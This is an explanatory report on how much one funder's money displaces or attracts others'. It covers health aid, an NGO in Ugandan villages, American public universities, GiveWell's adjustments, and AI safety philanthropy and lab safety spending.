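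Health aid seems likely to displace some government health spending, but the evidence doesn't settle whether a typical dollar of aid displaces 14 cents or a full dollar. It also doesn't show what happens when donors leave, because the equations assume that a fall in aid has the opposite effect to a rise, and aid was rising in most of the countries. Lu and colleagues warn that a finance ministry that moved money out of health may not move it back.

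Displaced health aid can still be useful, since a government may spend the money on schools or clean water. Batniji and Bendavid cite an analysis of aid to many sectors in which displaced aid did as much for economic growth and infant survival as aid that stayed in the sector donors intended. If that is right, donors who care about general welfare lose little when aid is displaced, though it is still a problem for those who must show voters a larger health budget.

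### Health workers in Ugandan villages

An NGO can reduce a public service even when the government's budget doesn't change. *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025) studies an NGO that recruited village health workers in rural Uganda. The government's village health workers were volunteers. The NGO's workers also gave free basic care, but they earned commission by selling products such as soap and fortified cooking oil.

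Where a village already had a government worker, the NGO hired that person about half the time. The rest of the time it hired someone else, so the village had two workers. The table shows infant deaths per 1,000 births, calculated from the estimates in the working-paper version of the study.

| Village | Without the NGO | With the NGO |
|---|---|---|
| No government health worker | 117 | 33 |
| Government worker, whom the NGO hires | 40 | 103 |
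| Government worker, with the NGO hiring someone else | 40 | 0 |

These numbers are not literally believable, because infant mortality of zero is implausible in a country where a national survey found 88 deaths per 1,000 births in rural areas. The directions of the effects are more credible, because the amount of care changed in the same way. The share of households receiving care from any health worker rose by 33 percentage points where there had been no government worker, and fell by 24 points where the NGO hired the existing government worker. Where the NGO hired a second worker, the share rose by 7 points, though that could be due to chance.

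Villages probably ended up worse off because the NGO's workers spent less time on health care than the government workers they replaced. Surveys suggest that the NGO's workers spent 3 to 5 hours a week on free health care and much of their remaining time selling, while another study found that government volunteers gave about 10 hours. If these figures are right, the NGO added 3 to 5 hours of care and removed 10, a displacement rate of 2 to 4. In another part of Uganda, government workers who applied to the NGO were also more likely than those who did not to say that earning money mattered most in a job.

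The evidence comparing the two kinds of hiring is weaker than the evidence on the overall effect of the NGO's arrival, because the NGO chose whom to hire. It tended to hire the government worker in smaller villages, where there were presumably fewer other candidates. Deserranno and colleagues controlled for village size and other differences, but they treat this comparison as descriptive. Their main conclusion is that an NGO adds to public health care where skilled people are plentiful and replaces it where they are scarce. An average over all the villages with a government worker would hide this difference, because the gains in one half would cancel most of the losses in the other.

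Other services can also lose staff, much as defence contracts can draw scientists away from other employers. In villages without a government health worker, the NGO's arrival reduced the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week by 5 percentage points, from 89 per cent. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that teachers had taken part-time jobs with the NGO, but had no data on teachers to confirm it.

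Officials can also shift their time to donor projects without changing employer. PDRI-DevLab (2026), a policy brief on donor projects in Uganda, reports that higher project allowances led government staff to spend more time on the projects and less on their regular duties. The government keeps paying their salaries, so public accounts would show no crowding out.

This may help reconcile the Ugandan results with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that governments spent more where NGOs received more aid. A volunteer costs the government little, so her departure barely changes the health budget even if her patients lose their care. A health ministry may also spend more in response, for example by training a replacement, without restoring the service.

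### Who gets the credit

Politicians have less reason to fund a service if voters already give them credit for one that someone else provides. *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision* (Springman 2022) used a randomized health programme in Uganda to test how an NGO's work affects political attitudes. People with access to the programme came to prefer NGO services to government ones, but they were no less engaged in politics and saw the government as no less legitimate. They also gave the president more credit, apparently because they thought powerful officials controlled where NGOs worked.

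This removes one reason for a government to compete with an NGO by improving its own services, and gives a president a reason to welcome NGOs and help them expand. Springman measured citizens' attitudes, not public budgets, so the experiment does not show whether the government spent less as a result.

### Gifts to American public universities

State legislatures can adjust how much they give public universities, which can also draw on tuition fees and gifts. Becker and Lindsay (1994), in *Does the Government Free Ride?*, asked whether American states cut this funding when private donors give more. Estimates have since varied widely. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, used data on more than 1,000 public colleges and universities and found a displacement rate of 0.83. Earlier estimates were 0.45 for the 1960s and 1.07 for the 1980s.

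Two years earlier, Sav used an instrumental variable to study the same question in *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (2010) and reached a different answer.

| Public institutions | Displacement rate, 2010 study | Displacement rate, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Universities awarding doctorates | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Colleges awarding master's degrees | Between −0.32 and −0.92 | 0.87 |
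| Two-year colleges | Between −0.32 and −0.92 | 1.10 |

For the smaller colleges, the two studies disagree about whether states give less or more when donations rise. The later study's rate of 1.10 would leave a two-year college 10 cents poorer for every dollar donated. The results for doctoral universities, which are more relevant to research, are closer together and suggest that states cut funding by roughly half of each gift.

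*Replacing state appropriations with alternative revenue sources* (2008) found that public universities with relatively low state funding raised slightly fewer gifts. This is some evidence against the explanation that legislatures only appear to free-ride on private gifts because universities that lose state money ask their alumni for more. The paper also found that replacing state money with donations greatly increased inequality between public universities.

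### Pilots that governments take over

Donors can also lead a government to spend more by paying for an early test that it would not risk funding itself. Federal money for the compact X-ray laser at Arizona State University followed early gifts, but that does not show that the gifts caused the federal funding. Government agencies might have paid for the tests a few years later, or funded the laser without them. Suppose a donor spends $1 million on a pilot, and the government then has a 20 per cent chance of starting a $20 million programme. The expected government spending is $4 million, which gives a displacement rate of −4 if there was no chance of the programme without the pilot. But if the chance would have been 15 per cent anyway, the gift added only $1 million in expected spending, and the rate is −1. If the government had been about to pay for the same pilot, the gift may only have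 saved it that expense.

Better evidence would come from comparing projects that narrowly won early money with projects that narrowly missed it, as Howell did for energy companies. But the later money in that study came from private investors, and a legislature may respond differently to a successful prototype.

A donor can instead give to the government directly. Lemos and Charles, in *Patriotic Philanthropy?*, point out that American law bars officials from accepting gifts but lets private donors pay for public projects they want the government to pursue. Such a donation may get a project started sooner, but it also lets the donor influence public priorities, and officials could still move government money elsewhere.

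Matching rules address free-riding more directly, because the government commits in advance to add money when donors give. Texas matches private gifts to some of its universities. According to Inside Higher Ed, researchers found that these universities received 37 per cent, or about $6.7 million, more in gifts each year than universities outside the programme. The state must pay its share, but the legislature can recover the cost by cutting the universities' general funding unless the rules protect that too.

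## AI safety: large donors and governments

AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, pays for most of this work outside the companies that build these systems. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the main funders gave about $566 million in 2025, of which $409 million, or 72 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving. There seems to be no study of how it responds when others give more. In a simple model, it would move about $6 million of its own money to other causes for every $10 million others give to AI safety. The true figure probably depends on whether the others pay for something Coefficient Giving would have funded itself.

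### Who pays

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund, an online platform for AI safety donations, compiled the figures below from grant lists, job advertisements and its own estimates. It last updated them on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
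| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 is lower, at 54 per cent, because the other funders expect their combined total to rise from $157 million to $852 million.

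Several of these organisations distribute other people's money, so some dollars are counted twice. Longview advises wealthy donors, Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen of them, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund began as a way to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants itself. The double counting makes little difference to the shares. Without the four smaller funders (BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund), Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 57 per cent. Leaving out the guess for the OpenAI Foundation would make more difference, raising the share to 62 per cent.

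The figures for the two years also cover different things. The $409 million for 2025 is the total of published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient Giving's forecast of around $1 billion for 2026 covers AI and biosecurity together. Its later figures are easier to compare. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026, with biosecurity counted separately. Using $351 million instead of $409 million would lower the 2025 share only to 69 per cent.

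The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on that company's value. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of these grants, so Manifund's figure of $250 million is an estimate. Some of that money will pay for work that other funders would not call AI safety.

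### Government programmes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests powerful AI models before companies release them and funds outside research. The science and technology ministry planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The £60 million is about $80 million, or 4 per cent of what the donors in the table expect to give in 2026.

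In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million would raise the institute's yearly budget by half if it were spent evenly over the four years to 2029/30. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in resources.

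In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Manifund lists AI Forge's awards at about $1.5 million each for one year. The programme would have to make more than 600 awards of that size to match what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026.

### How GiveWell adjusts for other funders

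How much a grant added depends on what other funders would have done without it. GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes by how much good they do per dollar, includes this in its estimates. It uses "leverage" for cases where its grant leads others to spend more on a programme, and "funging", from "fungible", for cases where the grant leads them to spend less. GiveWell compares what each funder would do with and without the grant, and counts the good that funder's money would do in each case.

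Suppose GiveWell is considering a $1 million grant for mosquito nets, and that nets do 10 units of good per dollar. There is a 30 per cent chance that another funder would have bought the same nets. If so, the grant frees $1 million for that funder, which spends it on something that does 5 units of good per dollar. The expected value of the grant is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 units per dollar

or 15 per cent less than it first appeared. This is the formula (1 − d) + dv again, with d at 0.3 and v at 0.5. Now suppose the grant also leads a government to add 20 cents per dollar that would otherwise have done 2 units of good per dollar. The leverage is worth 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 units, which brings the total to 10.1.

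The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. An estimate of a 30 per cent chance that another funder would have paid is usually a judgement based on conversations with that funder and its past behaviour. Even so, grantmakers who use the method have to estimate something that many donors ignore.

Good Ventures also funds GiveWell's recommendations, and a 2026 decision about that funding shows how strongly these donors respond to one another. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its allocation for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money from Good Ventures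 and other donors in later years. It wanted to fund good programmes now, while few others could, and help them grow enough to use the later money.

Other donors immediately asked whether they should still give to GiveWell. Few people who give to a food bank follow its other funders this closely. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person suggested that the grant freed them to give elsewhere that year. Another replied that this assumed GiveWell would spend a fixed total however much it received. If the total were fixed, the new money would completely displace other gifts, but GiveWell can fund programmes that it would previously have rejected. It had already lowered its minimum standard from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that this makes an extra dollar to GiveWell less valuable, and called some movement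 of donors to other causes "perfectly rational".

### A fund shared by governments, donors and companies

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group that included British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In February 2026 new partners helped bring in another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the total.

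OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant lets the fund support more already-vetted projects. This is plausible, because the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At an average of about £450,000 per project, the extra £12 million could have paid for about 27 of the 60. The original £15 million also stayed in the fund, so the new money probably displaced little or nothing there.

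The fund may have displaced other funding for AI safety. Some of the 27 projects might otherwise have won grants from Coefficient Giving, whose spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. OpenAI might also have given its $7.5 million to other outside researchers. Neither effect would appear in the fund's accounts.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not happen. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Meanwhile, members of the team that had run the fund left to start Resolution, a non-profit research group. Coefficient Giving promised it up to $160 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

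Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and Resolution's leader, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, and the government later increased the institute's budget. The government therefore does not seem to have cut back because a donor arrived. The case is closer to that of the Ugandan health workers than to that of the health ministries that cut their budgets, because a public programme lost staff to a donor-funded group. This may have reduced what the programme could do without changing what the government spent. Resolution says that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other groups for the same people.

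Coefficient Giving's grant could also have displaced other donors. Resolution originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant is $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and Coefficient Giving will be the only funder at first. Anyone else who had planned to contribute could therefore give to something else. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results, so the grant may eventually bring in other money.

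Open Philanthropy had earlier co-funded a National Science Foundation programme on AI safety. Congress sets the agency's budget, so the donor's money could have allowed the agency to spend less of its own on AI safety and more on other computer science. Or it could have led the agency to start a programme it would not otherwise have run. The joint budget does not show which happened, because we would need to know what the agency planned to spend before the donor made its offer.

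### Conditional gifts and a second donor

Jaan Tallinn has tried to draw in other donors by attaching conditions to his gifts. In July 2026 he offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other donors also gave $10 million. The fund uses a panel of evaluators to advise several donors on the same applications. Other donors' tentative pledges came to at least $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without Moskovitz, they would have come to about $9.3 million, short of the $10 million required. On those figures, his $5 million could have released Tallinn's entire $10 million, a displacement rate of −2 for the fund.

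That rate applies only near the threshold. Once other donors had promised $10 million, further pledges drew no more money from Tallinn, and by November Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million. Tallinn would probably have given most of the $10 million to AI safety anyway, since most of his money goes there. So the condition may have affected which fund received the money more than how much the field received.

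Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI laboratories to inspect one another's security, plus another $5 million in matching funds at a rate of 1:2. The advertised prize of $5 million to $20 million implies that he would add $1 for every $2 from others. Taken at face value, this is a displacement rate of −0.5. If he would have given the second $5 million whatever others gave, the true rate is zero.

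The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, when Tallinn was its only funder. In 2026 Moskovitz joined its main round with $29.03 million, and Tallinn gave $34.10 million. Tallinn's contribution fell by only $230,000, which would be a displacement rate of about 0.01.

The comparison assumes that Tallinn would have given the same amount in both years. Most AI safety funders gave more in 2026, and Tallinn might have too without Moskovitz. But the fund had forecast a total of only $14 million to $28 million for the main round, so Moskovitz's arrival might instead have encouraged Tallinn to give more. Moskovitz's $29 million may not be new to the field, because he is a main source of Coefficient Giving's money. If Good Ventures gave $29 million less to AI safety as a result, his contribution did not increase the field's total funding.

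The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new groups, closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. BlueDot has since given $9.15 million in small grants, but almost all of it in 2026, too late to have caused the 2025 fall. The fund's departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

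Most of the fund's remaining $3.7 million stayed in the field. About $2.8 million was set aside for existing applicants, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Part of BlueDot's growth also came from existing funding, because Coefficient Giving handed over its own programme of career grants in September, along with money to support it. Adding up BlueDot's grants would therefore overstate how much other donors replaced.

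### Which estimates carry over

The American evidence on charities probably understates how much large AI safety donors react to one another, because most people who give to a charity do not know what grants it receives. AI safety funders publish lists of grants, sit on the same panels and ask one another for advice. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to the field. The average displacement rate of 0.64 in laboratory experiments, where a few well-informed people share a cause, may be a better starting point. Even that could be too low, because large donors, unlike the students in these experiments, have staff to work out where their money would do the most good.

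Reduced fundraising by charities probably causes less displacement in AI safety than in the American data, where it explained nearly all of the loss. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to make bigger plans, and many of them want other funders so that they do not depend on it. In its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the AI safety research group FAR.AI lists five main funders and says this variety will help it remain independent and survive changes in funding. A group with that aim has a reason to keep raising money after it wins a large grant.

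The British lottery results, which showed little or no displacement at small charities, may be more relevant to new groups. A three-person research group may be unable to afford a new project without a grant. Displacement is much more likely at an established laboratory that several large funders already support.

Estimates of government free-riding are the least applicable to AI safety. In the studies of health aid, donors paid governments directly, often for services the governments already provided. Most AI safety donors pay independent groups instead. Britain also increased its spending in a year when private giving was growing quickly. This single budget decision does not support a displacement rate close to 1, but it cannot establish crowding in either, because growing concern about AI could have raised both government spending and private giving.

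DSIT says that each pound of public research spending brings in an average of £2 of private research spending. That average covers all British research, much of which companies can turn into products. A charity that tests dangerous AI models offers investors no financial return, so the figure should not be used to predict donations to AI safety.

### One large donor with several causes

In the donor model with logarithmic utility, a single donor withdraws 1 − a dollars of its own from a cause for each dollar that outsiders give, where a is the weight it puts on that cause. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About 40 per cent of that, $409 million, went to AI safety. If a is 0.4, an outsider who gives $10 million to AI safety leads Coefficient Giving to move $6 million to global health, animal welfare and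 its other causes, so AI safety gains only $4 million.

This calculation leaves out the $157 million that other funders were already giving. A pure altruist cares about total spending on the cause, so the weight should be based on that total. In 2025 it was $566 million, out of about $1,157 million for Coefficient Giving's budget plus the other funders' AI safety money. This makes *a* about 0.49 and the displacement rate 0.51. Both figures depend on treating the other funders' giving as fixed and Coefficient Giving as one donor, although more than $200 million of its $1 billion came from donors other than Good Ventures.

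The model suits Coefficient Giving better than it suits most donors. Coefficient Giving says it has historically tried to make the last dollar in each cause do about the same amount of good, and to move money when one cause offers more. If it responds to a donor's gift by moving $6 million from AI safety to malaria, a donor who shares its judgement therefore loses almost nothing, but a donor who cares only about AI safety loses 60 per cent of the gift's effect.

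The model works badly for smaller donors. Suppose one has $35 million a year and puts a weight of 0.8 on AI safety, which already receives $409 million from Coefficient Giving. Another dollar for AI safety is worth 0.8/409 to this donor, and a dollar for other causes is worth 0.2/35, about three times as much. A pure altruist in this position should give nothing to AI safety. Yet Tallinn, whose budget is about that size, gives most of it to the field. He may enjoy giving, but he also has his own priorities, such as speed limits and off-switches for AI. If he sees these as different from the work Coefficient Giving funds, an extra dollar for that work should displace little of his money.

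### Growing budgets

Coefficient Giving and other donors are both spending more on AI safety, but this does not show that either is crowding in the other. Faster progress in AI could explain both increases, because it has made more people worried about AI and raised the value of shares that some donors own. Other donors' giving could still be displacing some of Coefficient Giving's. For example, if Coefficient Giving would have spent $1,060 million in 2026 but spends $1,000 million because others gave $100 million, the displacement rate is 0.6, even though its spending has nearly tripled since 2025.

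A growing budget may weaken the trade-off between causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. By September 2026, staff time was the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, explains that finding people to start organisations the field lacks takes far more work per dollar than judging applications, and that the team closed a call for proposals to make time for that search.

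If staff time is the main limit, money that an outside donor frees may stay in Good Ventures' endowment for a few years instead of going straight to another cause. An outside donor who finds and checks projects independently, rather than relying on Coefficient Giving's advice, also saves its staff some time, which they can use to make other grants.

Expected donations can affect other funders' spending before they arrive. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding AI safety groups now partly so that they can make good use of a possible wave of new donations. If it moves $100 million of grants from 2028 to 2026 for this reason, a study of 2026 would find crowding in and a study of 2028 would find crowding out. Its total spending over the period would be the same, although the groups might benefit from getting the money sooner.

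### What Coefficient Giving would have funded

An average displacement rate of 0.6 can include grants with very different rates. Suppose a foundation has enough money to fund every project above a certain standard, and does so. If an outsider pays for one of those projects, the foundation saves the full cost and has no other project above the standard to spend it on, so the displacement rate is 1. If the outsider pays for a project below the standard, the rate is 0 because the foundation would never have funded it.

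The quality of a project is therefore a poor guide to what an outside donor adds. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. If an outside donor paid $10 million of this, Redwood would do the same work, and the donation would in effect fund whatever Coefficient Giving did with the money it saved.

Some good projects are unavailable to Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving gives the example of conservative groups working on AI policy. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* also listed political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute, and many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear to be under American influence. Donations to these projects should displace little funding, at least from Good Ventures.

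Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that it could usually point outside donors to projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar for AI safety. It was trying to recruit donors, so the estimate may be too high, and it is now out of date. Good Ventures gives much more now, so its last dollar may do less good, which would raise the ratio. But other donors have had a year to fund the best neglected projects, which could lower it. Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where other people recommend the grants, so his money may still reach some projects that Good Ventures would not fund.

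### New groups and independent money

A small early grant can lead to much larger ones. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 researchers at a time. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new groups, reports that the 30 it has launched have since raised $500 million. The funders chose to report these successes, and we do not know how much the same founders would have raised without that support.

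Even when an early grant causes a later one, the field may gain much less than the group that receives them. If a $100,000 grant helps a new group win $2 million from Coefficient Giving, the displacement rate for that group is −20. But if the $2 million would otherwise have gone to another AI safety group, the field gains only the first $100,000 and, perhaps, a better use for the $2 million.

The best-documented case of crowding in involves groups that want to limit their dependence on one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their budgets. Coefficient Giving says this can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another funder "unlocks" about a dollar from Good Ventures. For a group at its limit, the displacement rate is therefore about −1. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches.

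The displacement rate is less favourable for the field as a whole, because Good Ventures has to take the matching dollar from other grants. If it takes the money evenly from all its causes, about 40 cents comes from other AI safety grants. Each outside dollar then brings AI safety another 60 cents, a displacement rate of −0.6. If the whole matching dollar comes from other AI safety grants, the rate is zero. A group below its limit gets no match.

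Independent funders can be useful even when they fully displace other money. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to see that better AI systems had made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of it. A second funder that makes different mistakes can keep good work going until the first one notices it. Displacement rates do not measure this benefit because they treat a dollar from any funder as equal.

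The source of the money matters most for groups that judge AI companies. Suppose a group that tests OpenAI's models receives $5 million from the OpenAI Foundation, and Coefficient Giving withdraws $5 million because the group no longer needs it. The group has the same budget, but it now depends on a funder that would lose wealth if the group's findings damaged OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid a similar conflict by donating its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, and Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

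## AI safety: research inside commercial labs

Companies that build advanced AI systems do their own safety research, and outside funding could lead them to do more or less of it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. Applying the elasticity estimated for defence research to AI safety would imply that companies add $5 or $6 for each outside dollar, but that figure isn't based on evidence about how AI companies behave. For outside safety funding as a whole, a displacement rate near zero is a better guess. Training researchers probably leads companies to do more safety research, while paying for tools they would otherwise have bought probably leads them to spend less.

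### What the companies spend

No leading AI company appears to publish a yearly safety budget in dollars. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate excludes staff pay and depends on which work the company counts as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

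The 6 per cent figure is hard to convert into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Much of that serves customers, so taking 6 per cent of the total would overstate its spending on safety. Each $1 billion of research computing would include $60 million for safety, so Anthropic would need nearly $17 billion of research computing a year to match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI and biosecurity in 2026.

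Staff counts come from outside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, argues that companies' investment in safety roles seems negligible compared with their spending on making their systems more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, leaving around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

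A count of full-time safety staff leaves out employees who work on safety part of the time. If another 1,000 employees spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the share to 4.3 per cent. The companies also define "safety" differently, so the total includes different kinds of job.

Publications are a less reliable guide to budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Safety's share of each lab's publications rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams had started to publish more. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project.

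Companies pay for safety fellowships too, but none of the leading ones appears to publish what they cost in total.

### Company money for outside researchers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a grant programme for independent researchers. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the programme began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. Even if the companies had paid all of it, they would have given an average of only about $830,000 each per year over three years.

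The fund spent most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and last announced new grantees in December 2025. According to Manifund, it now appears to be winding down. The Frontier Model Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. All four companies or their affiliates have since backed the Alignment Project or other calls for proposals, so they may have moved some of their money elsewhere rather than withdrawn it as other donors grew.

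In one of those calls, in 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and three other funders together offered up to $10 million for research on how AI agents interact, with individual awards of up to $1 million. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research at American and British institutions. With the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, the total is at most about $33 million, some of it from philanthropists. AI safety's main funders gave 17 times as much in 2025 alone. The comparison leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity, and companies that have not published what they gave.

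The largest commitment comes from Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs. In October 2026 it promised computing valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for British academic research on the safety and security of AI agents, as The News International reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The recipients include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, but Nvidia had not said how it would divide the computing among them when Radar Digital published *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

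Researchers will receive computing capacity through British cloud companies instead of grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). This may cost Nvidia well under $250 million, since a chipmaker can supply computing for less than its customers pay. The value to researchers depends on what they would have bought without the gift. If a university group receives computing worth $5 million and would have bought $1 million of it anyway, its computing rises by $4 million, a displacement rate of 0.2, and it can spend the saved $1 million on staff. If the group has too few staff to use the extra computing, much of the gift is wasted.

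### Knowledge, people and finished products

Arora and colleagues found that university doctorates increased companies' research, while university patents reduced it. Safety funding from outside the labs also produces published knowledge, trained people and finished products, but the products are mostly tests, software and audits. A free safety test doesn't take customers from a company as a rival's patented invention can, so it should reduce a lab's spending only where the lab would have paid for something similar.

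Published methods cost little to copy. For example, Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stricter precautions to more capable models, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework a few months later. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* notes that critics might call OpenAI's version derivative. Copying would have saved OpenAI some planning, but adopting such a policy can still raise a company's spending, because it commits the company to testing each new model, which takes staff and computing power.

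Companies sometimes have to spend money before they can use public knowledge. In 2023 the drug company Roche opened an institute where its scientists work with academics on organoids, small lab-grown tissues that may predict drug responses better than animals do. Arora and colleagues give this as an example of public knowledge making a company's own inventions cheaper. But they found that companies respond little to papers on average, so a useful safety paper will not necessarily change a lab's budget.

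Outside funding is most likely to crowd in companies' own research spending by training researchers. Some of the best-known AI researchers work for companies rather than universities, as Arora and colleagues observe, so public funding for doctorates has supplied these companies with staff. Arora and colleagues also cite Tartari and Stern, who found that federal funding for universities led to more local start-ups but funding for national laboratories did not. This may be because universities train students and most national laboratories do not. However, there seems to be no documented case of an AI company increasing its safety research budget because outsiders had trained more people.

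The effect could be large even if few of those people increase a lab's headcount. Suppose a donor spends $100,000 to train a researcher, and a lab then employs them at a cost of $500,000 a year. If the lab would have filled the same post with someone else, its safety spending does not change. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the lab created the post because a good candidate was available, its expected safety spending rises by $100,000 in the first year. This equals the donor's spending, so the displacement rate is −1. However, if the lab hired the researcher away from a non-profit, the field gains less than the lab does.

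Finished tests and tools could replace work that labs would have paid for. One aim of the Frontier Model Forum's fund is to support standardised outside tests of what AI systems can do. Suppose four companies would each have spent $1 million on much the same test. A shared test costing $1 million saves them $3 million in total, and safety suffers only if the shared test is worse or if all four now miss the same problem. No lab seems to have reported cutting its own work after an outsider did it, but a lab would have little reason to announce such a cut, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that cuts don't happen.

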